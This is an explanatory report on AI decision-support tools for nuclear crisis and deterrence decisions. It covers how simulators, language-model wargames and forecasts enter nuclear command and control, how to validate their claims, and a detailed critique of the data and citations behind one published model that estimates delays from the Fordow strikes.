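# AI decision-support tools for nuclear deterrence and crisis timing: what they claim and how to validate them

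## What these tools are and where they enter nuclear decisions

A decision-support tool is software that supplies assessments, forecasts or options to a person who decides. In nuclear policy, that person is a head of government or an official who advises one. Some developers of recent tools claim that their software can simulate a nuclear crisis or estimate how an opponent will respond to a move, and a few claim that theirs can identify the right moment to strike, wait or negotiate. In 2025, for example, Wei Meng published the Fordow delay model and claimed that it links strikes on a nuclear site to a "diplomatic window", a period in which negotiation would be more likely to succeed. Most military AI now in use supports decisions rather than making them, according to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025).

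Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by threatening harm. In the simplest model, an opponent holds back when p × C is greater than G, where G is what it expects to gain from an attack, p is the probability it assigns to being punished, and C is the harm it expects from the punishment. All three are the opponent's own estimates, which satellites and radar don't measure. Successful deterrence is also hard to observe, because an opponent who was deterred behaves like one who never meant to attack. Compellence is the use of threats or limited force to make an opponent do something, such as halt a weapons programme or withdraw troops. It usually needs a deadline, which is one reason there is demand for advice about timing.

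A crisis is a period in which leaders see a serious threat, have little time and think war more likely than usual. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions for language models, divides escalation into five choices: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. It groups these into three tiers (none, conventional and nuclear) and does not treat the five as a strict ladder.

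Nuclear command and control is the system a state's leaders use to direct its nuclear forces. US doctrine gives it five functions, which Shanahan (2025) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Force management covers the training, deployment and upkeep of forces. Planning sets out how they would be used. Situation monitoring collects and assesses information about forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making covers assessment, review and consultation about nuclear use, and force direction carries out the leader's decision. Launch authority, the power to order nuclear use, is a small part of nuclear command and control. In the United States, the president alone holds it (Brookings, *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*, 2020).

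### The path of one piece of advice

US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and human operators interpret the results (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Such a filter does not control any weapons, but its settings determine how many false alarms reach the operator and how many real missiles are filtered out before anyone sees them.

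The operator then has to judge whether the signal means an attack. In September 1983, sunlight passing through clouds caused a Soviet early-warning system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not pass the report on as an attack. According to Messmer, Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. Neither reason came from the sensor data. Agahi writes more generally that AI may detect a launch well and still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a threat.

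The operator's report goes to analysts, who combine it with other intelligence. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Software at this stage can affect which reports an analyst reads first and which events seem related, and it can also write the summary. Shanahan worries most about uses outside the formal nuclear system, because the officials who rely on an assessment may not know that AI contributed to it. He wants US leaders to require staff to disclose explicitly any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

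Errors can also enter when text passes from one office to another. On 9 November 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off because a recorded exercise scenario had spread beyond the headquarters of North American Aerospace Defense Command. Built-in checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts the episode and imagines a present-day version, in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label disappears on the way, and the officer at the end sees three consistent documents that all derive from one invented event. No one has reported a real case of this kind.

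Planners next turn the assessment into a short list of options for the leader to compare. Tools that simulate crises or predict responses fit most naturally here, since a planner can attach to each option the tool's estimate of the other side's probable response. Which options are listed matters as much as the estimates. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice format leaves out conditional negotiation, consultation with allies, private signalling and requests for more information. A leader who receives a list with the same gaps can choose freely among the options and still never consider sending the other side a private message.

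If the plan is to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, a leader may have only minutes to decide. A simulation of a month-long crisis can hardly help in those minutes, except through plans that staff used it to draw up beforehand. In other cases, Shanahan allows for days or weeks of deliberation. Analysts disagree about whether AI would give leaders more or less time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that faster processing of warning data could give them more. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists shorter decision time among the risks of AI and longer decision time among the possible benefits. It places analysis, planning and decision support among the uses that could raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on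 who uses the software and for what.

Public evidence that AI is used in the systems around nuclear decisions is much stronger than evidence that it is used in the decisions themselves. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no sign that any nuclear-armed state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought it was almost certain to spread through neighbouring systems. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, is a little less reassuring. She uses open sources to list areas where AI may have entered US nuclear forces or is now entering them, including diagnostics for nuclear communications and the use of OpenAI models at the national laboratories. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's main AI effort is elsewhere, in planning, intelligence analysis, operations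 and office work, and the US military has used AI for analysis and planning in its campaign in Iran.

### What the pledges of human control cover

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, which leaves Israel and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements, which differ in wording. India's foreign secretary spoke of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", while Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A government could keep either promise even if its leader worked from a briefing written entirely by software.

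The American, British and French wording is broader. The three governments promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, and decision-support tools inform such decisions. But they promise only that a human will take part. They do not limit what software may contribute or specify how closely the human must check it. An analyst who forwards a model's summary after a glance has arguably met the condition.

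The phrase "in the loop" is also of little help. Under the US Defense Department's 2012 definition, a human is in the loop when a weapon requires an operator to select and authorise the engagement of specific targets. A human "on the loop" supervises the weapon and can stop it. Both terms describe control over a weapon that is about to act, so they do not cover a tool that produces a forecast or a list of options. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or constraints on how states might use AI tools in nuclear operations. Saalman finds it difficult to establish which stages of a nuclear decision the Chinese and American commitments would cover, partly because the two states disclose very different amounts about their command systems.

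Governments have shown little interest in closing this gap together. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI or human control.

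Pledges to keep launch authority in human hands may not be enough to contain the nuclear risks of AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand the launch decision to a machine in any case, and that AI instead raises the danger through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. If that is right, the pledges forbid something that governments had little wish to do. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) likewise counts decision-support systems among the new pathways to escalation, and judges that none of the main international efforts on military AI deals with them adequately.

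### Three kinds of tool

The tools planners might consult work in quite different ways, so it helps to identify each one's inputs and outputs.

A simulator takes a description of a situation and a set of rules, and computes what happens next. The user might enter each side's forces and the date of a move, and the program returns a sequence of events or a final quantity, such as the length of a delay. Detailed simulations are slow. If one run takes ten hours, a thousand variations take more than a year on a single machine. Developers therefore often run the simulation a few hundred times with different inputs and train a neural network, called a surrogate model, to reproduce the results. The surrogate then estimates the simulation's output for new inputs in a fraction of a second.

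This speed has a price, and a little notation makes it clear. For a given input x, let s(x) be the simulation's result, m(x) the surrogate's result, and y what would really happen. Then

|m(x) − y| ≤ |m(x) − s(x)| + |s(x) − y|

The first term on the right is the error that the surrogate adds, and the second is the error of the simulation itself. Developers can easily measure the first term by comparing the surrogate with simulation runs not used to train it. The comparison doesn't measure the second term, because a surrogate can match a simulation almost perfectly even when the simulation is wrong.

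Language models enter nuclear decisions as advisers or as simulated players. An adviser receives a written scenario and returns a recommendation. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the prompt describes a situation, puts a named state in the decision-maker's position and lists the options in random order, and the model returns one option with a short rationale. A simulated player acts as a state, leader or team in a crisis game. It receives the history of the game so far and returns a move, which becomes part of the next player's input. In a study by Payne, models led opposing states through several turns of a nuclear crisis. Each game produces a transcript, and many games produce a count of how often each outcome occurred. If the simulated opponent backs down in seven games out of ten, the 70 per cent describes the outputs of a language model under one set of instructions. A planner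 may be tempted to write "70 per cent likely" beside an option, but someone would first have to show that the figure applies to a government.

Statistical forecasts of conflict use historical records. The input is typically a table with one row for each country, or pair of countries, in each month or year, and columns for factors such as military spending, trade and earlier disputes. The output is a probability, for instance a 4 per cent chance that a new armed dispute will begin within six months. Researchers have coded large numbers of disputes by whether states threatened or used force, which provides plenty of data on conventional conflict but little on nuclear conflict. Shanahan counts two uses of nuclear weapons in war and relatively few crises in which leaders may have seriously considered using them. A developer who wants more cases has to borrow them from other kinds of crisis, and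 Messmer warns that a system trained this way is more likely to miss or misinterpret the signals in a nuclear one.

A single product can combine these methods. For example, a forecast may set the starting conditions for a simulation, and a language model may write up the result in confident prose. A reviewer therefore has to trace each number in a briefing back to the component that produced it.

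### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification is checking that a model meets its specification. Validation is checking that a model represents the real world well enough for a stated use, by comparing it with the real events, data or people it should resemble (the referent). Accreditation is a responsible official's decision to accept the model for that use.

A flight simulator shows how the three fit together. Engineers verify the program by checking that it correctly computes the equations in its specification for how the aircraft responds to the controls. They validate it for training by comparing its behaviour with recordings from real flights and testing whether pilots who practised on it can handle the real aircraft. An aviation authority may then accredit it, so that hours in the simulator count towards a licence.

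Now suppose the manufacturer wants to use the same simulator to certify a new wing. The simulator takes the wing's lift from a table of measured values and does not represent the metal or the load at which the wing would break. Its success in training ten thousand pilots is therefore no evidence of the wing's strength. The simulator is still good for training, but the new use requires a different referent. Instead of flight recordings, the engineers need tests that load real wings until they break.

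A crisis simulation also needs to be validated for its intended use. A staff college might reasonably use one to teach officers how quickly a confrontation can get out of hand, and could validate it by examining what the officers learn. An adviser who wants the same software to predict that an opponent will back down within ten days needs evidence of how real governments behaved under comparable threats, which is much harder to get. Shanahan doubts that any current model or simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command and control during a real crisis, and he regards exercises and wargames as crucial but insufficient. Verification only checks the software against its specification, so a developer can complete it and report excellent results without comparing the tool with any real crisis.

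## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Developers often leave a tool's intended use vague or describe several uses at once, so a reviewer first has to work out what they are claiming. Claims about crisis tools fall into four kinds: that the tool explores possibilities, explains past cases, predicts outcomes or recommends an action. Each generally needs more evidence than the one before.

### Four kinds of claim

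Suppose a tool simulates a dispute in which one state has blockaded an island and another has to respond.

An exploration claim is that the tool finds possible courses of events that planners might have missed. In one run, for example, a third state may close its ports to both navies. The developer needs to show that this could happen, though not that it is likely, and that planners who use the tool find more such possibilities than planners who don't.

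An explanation claim is about why a past event happened, such as why an earlier blockade ended after a month. Many explanations will fit a single case. The developer therefore needs facts that contradict rival explanations, and further cases not used to build the tool.

A prediction claim gives the probability of an outcome that nobody knows yet, such as a 30 per cent chance that the blockading state will withdraw within 60 days. Matching past cases is weak evidence for such a claim, because a developer can adjust a model until it matches them. Forecasts that the developer recorded in advance are much better evidence, when compared with what happened and with the forecasts of a simpler method.

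A recommendation claim is that the user should do one thing rather than another, such as offer talks today instead of issuing a threat. It needs a prediction for every option, including those the leader will reject, and it needs a judgement of how good or bad each outcome would be. For an option a, the calculation is

V(a) = Σ P(outcome if the leader chooses a) × U(outcome)

where U is the value placed on the outcome. Say that talks have a 60 per cent chance of a settlement worth 10 points, so V is 6. A threat has an 80 per cent chance of the same settlement and a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war. If L is the loss from nuclear war, V for the threat is 8 − 0.01L, and the threat comes out ahead whenever L is below 200. A tool could have every probability right and still give terrible advice because a programmer set L at 100. No record of past crises supplies that number.

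The one exception to this order is that a tool can predict without explaining anything. Sailors forecast storms from a falling barometer, but pushing the needle back up would not prevent the storm. A tool that predicts without explaining therefore cannot support a recommendation.

### The case for using them

War games take a long time to prepare. Typically an analyst writes down how each side's forces might behave, codes this into a simulation and studies the output. *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, published in 2025 by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), describes an attempt to give this work to a language model. APL does research for the US military, and its team connected the model to AFSIM, a program that military analysts commonly use to simulate weapons platforms and battles. The test scenario had two friendly players and one enemy,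 and a human or a language model could play any of the three. The team has set up a new scenario in less than two weeks, and it thinks the whole cycle of planning and running a game could shrink from months to a few days.

The laboratory calls this combination GenWar Sim. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim*, even novices can use it to explore "plausible courses of action", which is a fairly modest claim. Bob Chalmers, the team's technical lead, imagines a larger role, in which AI does the work of officers who draw up plans for a commander and play them out against each other, with thousands of variations instead of a few. The software would then be helping to choose a plan, so APL would need evidence that it can recommend plans, not just explore them. Chalmers says commanders will need to see the reasoning behind the AI's suggestions before they can have appropriate confidence in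 them.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is more concerned with the shortage of good players. Generals and White House officials can rarely spare a day to play, and Chinese or Russian citizens with government connections are even harder to recruit. Its paper *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* also puts the cost of a typical government war game at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. With simulated players, analysts could run a game many times and vary how it starts, whereas designers now tend to choose a worst-case opening, which pushes every game towards war. Analysts could also record every prompt so that other people could repeat the game.

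That is a good argument, and much of it holds even if the simulated players are poor copies of real leaders. A crude opponent can still expose a plan that works from only one starting position. The essay is less consistent about prediction. It accepts that games "cannot predict the future", but it also cites studies in which synthetic data matched the responses of different human groups. It suggests that this could help in drawing "predictive conclusions for specific sides". Matching the responses of large groups is poor evidence that a model can predict the choices of a few leaders in a crisis. Readers should also bear in mind that one of the essay's three authors is head of federal delivery at Scale AI.

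Leo Keay makes the best case for using these tools in nuclear strategy in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He points out that nuclear theory rests on a small number of crises, some theoretical models and limited war games. Keay gives a language model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. He then repeats the exercise hundreds of times under different conditions. The scenarios include a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035 that also involves Russia.

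Strategists could use such runs to test ideas like escalation dominance, the belief that a side able to prevail at every level of violence can deter the other from going higher. A single plausible run in which the idea fails is enough to show that it depends on an unstated condition, which the strategist can then look for. Keay adds that refusing to use AI is also risky, because leaders would be relying on narrower evidence in a field where mistakes are catastrophic.

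Keay says that his goal is exploration and that prediction is the wrong benchmark. But he reports that nuclear first use in the simulations tends to come when a side is about to lose the conventional war in a region, before the state's survival is in question, and he concludes that nuclear use is "most plausible" at this point. If he means real wars, as he seems to, this is a prediction. He says that tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led him to similar conclusions, but he had drawn on both to design the simulations, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

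McDonnell and colleagues, at the research organisation CNA, make the more concrete claim that software could give a leader under attack extra time. A long-range missile fired between the United States and Russia or China takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive, and forces need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out an order once they receive it. That leaves at most 15 to 25 minutes for detection, assessment, consultation and choice. Software might warn of an attack sooner or transmit orders faster. It could also save time earlier in a crisis. In 1962, analysts alerted senior officials at least 36 hours after a flight photographed Soviet forces in Cuba.

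The same study describes how AI could help calm a crisis. A tool could warn that a routine missile test or reconnaissance flight would cross one of the opponent's red lines. It could also propose restrained options when no adviser will. McDonnell and colleagues believe that most of President Kennedy's advisers in 1962 recommended steps that would have led to nuclear war, and that Adlai Stevenson and, to a lesser extent, George Ball were the exceptions. They also suggest that AI could find hidden patterns in the behaviour of an adversary's leaders that clarify what they value. This is an explanation claim, but it would become a prediction once someone based a threat on it.

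The claim about time is unusually easy to test. An evaluator can time the same exercise with and without the tool, including the time staff spend checking its output. If the tool saves six minutes of analysis but officers need four to check it, the leader gains two. The claim that leaders decide better with two more minutes is separate. McDonnell and colleagues warn that if the United States, Russia and China all use AI to move faster, each could have less and less time.

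### Official programmes

The US government has its own deterrence project but has published only one sentence about what it will do. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, set up seven "pace-setting projects" in its January 2026 AI strategy. One of them, Project Grant, is meant to take deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The department's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, repeats the sentence. Neither document mentions nuclear weapons or explains who would be under pressure, what the results would measure, or whether the software would simulate, forecast or advise.

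Defense One (2026) took the sentence to be about making "posture planning" more dynamic, a reasonable guess. In May, Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, described the project in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) using the strategy's own words. The strategy called for an initial demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026. No demonstration or result appears to be public, though the work may be classified. The Pentagon has since renamed the AI office, and *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want it to publish more, as it did under its old name.

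Other programmes are easier to place among the four kinds of claim. *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Air Force first used a platform called WarMatrix in a two-week war game that ended on 27 March 2026 and involved more than 150 people. The game evaluated military concepts and the design of future forces, and the software recorded decisions and evidence so that analysts could trace them afterwards. This use of WarMatrix is mostly exploration. Ender's Foundry, another of the seven projects, is supposed to speed up AI-enabled simulation in general.

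Agent Network comes much closer to making recommendations. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reports that the network's AI agents scan intelligence and turn it into structured options for commanders "within seconds". The department promises rigorous testing and says that humans will keep authority over targeting decisions, but that authority does not correct for options the agents leave out.

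The strategy puts speed first. It requires the AI office to measure how quickly the projects deploy their tools and complete their operational cycles, and it lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". Usage and "mission impact" will largely determine future funding. The closest thing to an accuracy measure is a planned benchmark for "model objectivity", which appears in a passage about ideological tuning. The department also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, so the model inside a tool could change several times during a three-month validation.

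### Speed and realism are poor evidence of accuracy

In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, a Pentagon official says that an Army corps used generative AI to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months. This is evidence that the staff saved time, which is a real benefit. To test whether the orders were good, the Army could ask experienced planners to grade old and new orders without knowing which ones were written with AI.

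APL's announcement has a similar gap. The laboratory tested whether a language model could play the analyst's part in a loop with the simulation, and reported "a resounding yes". Its evidence is that the loop worked and was fast. The announcement doesn't compare the model's choices with those of human analysts, or the simulated results with a real operation. Two months later, a Defense Department information centre reprinted the announcement and filed it as external material, but a hurried reader could easily mistake its appearance on a military website for independent confirmation.

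Fast tools also produce very precise numbers. If a simulated opponent backs down in a share p of n independent runs, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a simulated opponent has a 70 per cent chance of backing down in each run, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 14 percentage points after ten runs and less than half a point after ten thousand. But if real opponents back down in 30 per cent of comparable crises, the ten-thousand-run estimate is wrong by about 40 points, even though it looks far more authoritative than the ten-run estimate.

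Realism can mislead people in much the same way. GenWar Sim and WarMatrix both use physics-based models to work out the results of moves. Physics can establish whether a ship could reach a port by Thursday, but not whether the government there will give way when it arrives. An officer who notices that the ships move at the right speed and the simulated ministers speak convincingly may start to trust the whole simulation.

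Winning a game is also weak evidence. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes plans for US service members to play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. A strong AI player could be an excellent training partner, but it might win by doing things that no real opponent would do, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster with moves that no human would choose.

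Some of the pressure to overinterpret these results comes from the users. In a magazine article reposted as Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, the war-gaming scholar Jacquelyn Schneider recalls hearing commanders ask for someone who could take all the results of a war game and, in a crisis, tell them "what the solution is". That recommendation would be based on an exercise that may have been designed only to explore.

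Some war-gamers are trying to set a higher standard. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) separates analytic games, which test specific hypotheses under controlled conditions, from games for teaching or exploration. It found that most of the self-described analytic games it reviewed lacked enough control runs or an adequate measure of statistical significance. In the article's own small trial, simulated players avoided war until one side was told to settle a border dispute on its own terms, after which nuclear weapons were used. A percentage from such a game means little unless the developer also states the players' instructions.

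### A form for rewriting the claim

A reviewer can ask the developer to rewrite any claim by filling in six entries. If the developer can't, the reviewer can propose a version and ask whether the developer accepts it.

The *quantity predicted* has to be something that two people could record separately and agree on. The *population of cases* defines where the claim applies. The developer should fix it before seeing any results, because otherwise they could dismiss any failure as a special case. The *time horizon* defines when the prediction will be judged. Meng's phrase "diplomatic window", for example, doesn't by itself specify when the window opens or closes.

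The *comparison method* is what the user would rely on without the tool, such as the base rate (how often the event occurs in cases of this kind) or the judgement of experienced analysts. The *decision served* is the choice that the output will inform, which determines how much harm an error could do. The last entry is the *result that would refute the claim*, which the developer must write down before the test.

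"Supports deterrence assessment" is a typical vague claim, and Project Grant's "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" is an official example. The table gives one possible testable version of each. The second is only an illustration, since the department hasn't said what its phrase means.

| Entry | "Supports deterrence assessment" | "Dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
|---|---|---|
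| Quantity predicted | Probability that a state will use military force after another state publicly warns it not to | Number of times per month that a rival's aircraft enter an ally's air-defence zone |
| Population of cases | All such public warnings between states, listed by an outside researcher under a fixed rule | Months in which planners in one region have at least two approved peacetime exercises to choose from |
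| Time horizon | 90 days after the warning | 30 days after the exercise begins |
| Comparison method | The base rate, and forecasts by regional analysts with the same information | The planners' usual choice, with a lottery deciding each month whether to follow them or the tool |
| Decision served | Whether to assign analysts to a full study of that opponent | Which approved exercise to hold |
| Result that would refute the claim | Over 100 new warnings, the tool's forecasts are no more accurate than the base rate | Over the trial, the rival's flights are no less frequent in the months that follow the tool's choice |

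The first version is a prediction, and it shows why the comparison method matters. Suppose that force follows 10 of the 100 warnings. A program that always answers "no force" will be right 90 per cent of the time and tell nobody anything. A better measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The program that always says 0 per cent scores 0.10. A forecaster who always gives the base rate of 10 per cent scores

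0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09

The tool therefore has to score below 0.09, by more than luck would explain, and it also has to beat the analysts.

The second version is a recommendation, since the tool chooses the exercise. It also covers only half of the original sentence, so "interpretable results" needs its own entry. One way to test this is to show some analysts the tool's reasons and others only its choices, then change one fact in the scenario and ask both groups to predict the tool's next choice. If the analysts who saw the reasons do no better, the reasons haven't helped them understand the tool.

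Most of the cases in the first version would be conventional disputes. If the developer limits the claim to nuclear crises, there are too few cases to test it. The developer may still be able to make an exploration claim, for example that in a two-hour session planners with the tool will list at least two more feasible responses by the opponent than planners without it, as judged by a panel that doesn't know who used the tool. A staff college could run that test in an afternoon with forty officers, and the claim would fail if the two groups listed equally many feasible responses.

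## Checking the data, labels and cited standards

Once a developer has committed to a precise claim, a reviewer can check the data behind it. It makes sense to do this early, because it takes little effort and no later test can fix a model trained on wrong labels. For a published model, the paper and an afternoon spent looking up its references are often enough to start with. Meng describes the data for the Fordow delay model at length, so it is a good case to practise on.

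### How the Fordow delay model works

On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, including Fordow, a plant inside a mountain where Iran used centrifuges to enrich uranium. Meng's model estimates how many days such an attack delays the nuclear programme.

Meng, the paper's only author, posted it on arXiv, a repository that screens papers but doesn't peer-review them. There appears to be no peer-reviewed version, public code or official user. Readers could still mistake the model for a finished product, because Meng describes an interactive version that returns results in under 70 milliseconds.

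The user first describes an attack and its target as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The points stand for things like aircraft, parts of the plant and layers of rock, and the lines show how they affect each other.

Meng then simulated the damage with GEANT4, which tracks subatomic particles, and COMSOL, which solves general engineering problems. The simulations covered 112 combinations of attack and ground conditions, each run at least five times. Each run produced a damage index between 0 and 1, the share of a structure that no longer functions. Meng then trained a surrogate model to predict the index directly.

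Last comes a graph neural network, which passes information along the lines of the graph so that each point's values depend on its neighbours. It combines the damage index with the description of the attack and outputs a delay in days, from which Meng goes on to derive the diplomatic window. During training, the network adjusts itself to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = average of (f(G, X, W) − Y)² + two penalties

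Here f is the network's prediction, G is the graph, X holds the properties of its points, W holds the attacker's choices, and Y is the label, the delay the network should learn to predict. The two penalties concern cause and effect. The first term rewards the network for matching Y whether or not Y is correct, so the reviewer must next find out where Y came from.

### Where the labels came from

Ideally, each label would be the number of days by which a real attack delayed a real programme. Nobody had that number when Meng was writing, so Meng combined three public estimates. The first was a delay of three to six months, from a preliminary US Defense Intelligence Agency report described by the Associated Press. The second was a repair period of 60 to 120 days, which Meng attributes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The third came from Israel's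 atomic energy commission, which, according to Meng, said that Fordow no longer worked and that the effects might last more than a year. In Meng's reference list, the news reports on the damage date from 22 to 26 June, so the labels rest on what people believed in the first few days.

The only IAEA document in Meng's reference list, *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025), does not support the IAEA figure. It contains no repair period and no findings about the state of the plant's internal systems. In it, the agency says that the fighting had interrupted its inspections and that it was following events through information from Iran's nuclear regulator. Meng also lists the document twice, with the dates 23 June and 26 June, while the agency's page is dated 24 June.

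Inspectors could not have produced such an estimate at the time. In the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025), published on the day of the American strikes, Director General Rafael Grossi said that nobody could determine the damage inside Fordow's enrichment halls with certainty. The next day he told the agency's board that no one, including the IAEA, had been able to fully assess the underground damage (UN News, 2025). The agency had carried out no inspections in Iran since Israel began its attacks on 13 June, according to The Irish Times (2025). Yet Meng also cites the IAEA for a "Field Recovery Assessment" and a "Fordow Facility Structural Atlas", neither of which is in the reference list.

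Even if all three estimates were sound, they would still measure different things. The American figure covers the whole nuclear programme, the second covers repairs at one plant, and the Israeli one covers how long the effects of losing that plant would last. A manufacturer with three factories might need four months to repair one after a fire but lose only three weeks of output, because the other two work overtime. Averaging four months and three weeks would give neither the repair time nor the lost output.

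Meng merges the estimates with a "Bayesian weighted average", but the description of the data gives no weights or starting assumptions. In the usual version of this method, an estimate x with standard deviation σ counts in proportion to 1/σ²:

merged estimate = Σ(x/σ²) / Σ(1/σ²)

merged standard deviation = 1 / √Σ(1/σ²)

Suppose an analyst enters 135 days with a standard deviation of 22.5 for the first estimate, 90 days with 15 for the second, and 450 days with 45 for the third. The merged estimate is 129 days with a standard deviation of 12, which is more precise than any of the three inputs even though the third is inconsistent with the other two. The formula assumes that the sources measured the same quantity independently, but these sources measured different quantities and may well have used the same satellite images. When estimates differ this much, a developer would do better to keep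 them separate and show the model's output for each.

Meng's final range for the labels is 45 to 365 days, and neither end matches the sources. The lowest figure in any of the three estimates is 60 days, and the Israeli estimate begins at 365 days, where Meng's range ends.

The three estimates also concern only one bombing, while the model needs a delay for each of 112 configurations, nearly all of them attacks that never took place. In the passage on accuracy, Meng takes these delays from COMSOL and corrects them with expert scores. A later passage adds a battlefield simulation and adjustments by military experts. These may all be stages of one process, but Meng doesn't explain how they fit together. COMSOL can calculate how steel responds to heat and force, but not how long Iran would take to buy replacement parts or whether its government would want to rebuild. In the long run, those factors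 probably affect the delay more than the physics does, and someone must have estimated them by judgement.

Meng acknowledges part of this in a passage on limitations, which says that the structure of such sites is highly confidential, that modellers have to reconstruct it by analogy, and that the labels depend heavily on senior experts. This description is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the confidence of the rest of the paper.

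### What later evidence shows about the delay

As of late 2026, nobody has been able to measure how the paper's labels compare with what happened. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, an agency report from November 2026, says that inspectors had visited only the nuclear plant at Bushehr and been unable to enter the other facilities.

Satellite images offer some indirect evidence. The Yeshiva World's *Five Months After the 12-Day War* summarises an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies images of nuclear sites. Five months after the strikes, the institute saw little activity at Fordow and judged that Iran could not enrich uranium in any significant quantity. This account is second-hand, and satellite images can't show what is happening inside the mountain at Fordow. But if the institute was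 right, a repair period of 60 to 120 days was too short.

The natural experiment then ended early. A new war began on 28 February 2026, 251 days after the American strikes, and nuclear sites came under attack again. After that, nobody could tell how much of any delay was due to the first attack. If Fordow was still out of action when the new war began, its delay can only be recorded as "at least 251 days", which statisticians call a censored observation. Meng's labels run to 365 days, and this case can't show which value in the last third of that range is correct.

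It has also become clearer that Fordow's recovery is separate from the programme's. Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* reports that CSIS analysts examined six years of images of another underground site. They found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier point, although the site did not appear to be enriching uranium. Ynetnews' *Satellite images reveal renewed activity at nuclear site Israel struck in Iran* describes a clean-up and regular traffic at a suspected weapons-development site in Tehran. A government that moves its work elsewhere may never repair the old plant. The number of days until Fordow reopens would then be undefined, even though the programme had continued.

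The best public figures on how far the strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme come from anonymous officials. According to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, American agencies thought before June 2025 that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. After the strikes they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, and it had not changed by May 2026. Based on the midpoints of the two ranges, the strikes added about six months.

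Those six months can't be counted as a match for Meng's labels, because the officials were estimating how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. That estimate could stay the same for most of a year, while the time left to repair a plant would have shrunk. The intelligence estimate also depends on Iran's remaining stock of highly enriched uranium, which The Straits Times notes the IAEA has been unable to locate with confidence. The Israeli military assessed that the 2025 attacks had set the programme back by years, as Ynetnews reports. About seventeen months after the strikes, public estimates range from roughly half a year to several years, and none of them measures the quantity that Meng's model predicts.

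### What an error of 4.17 days measures

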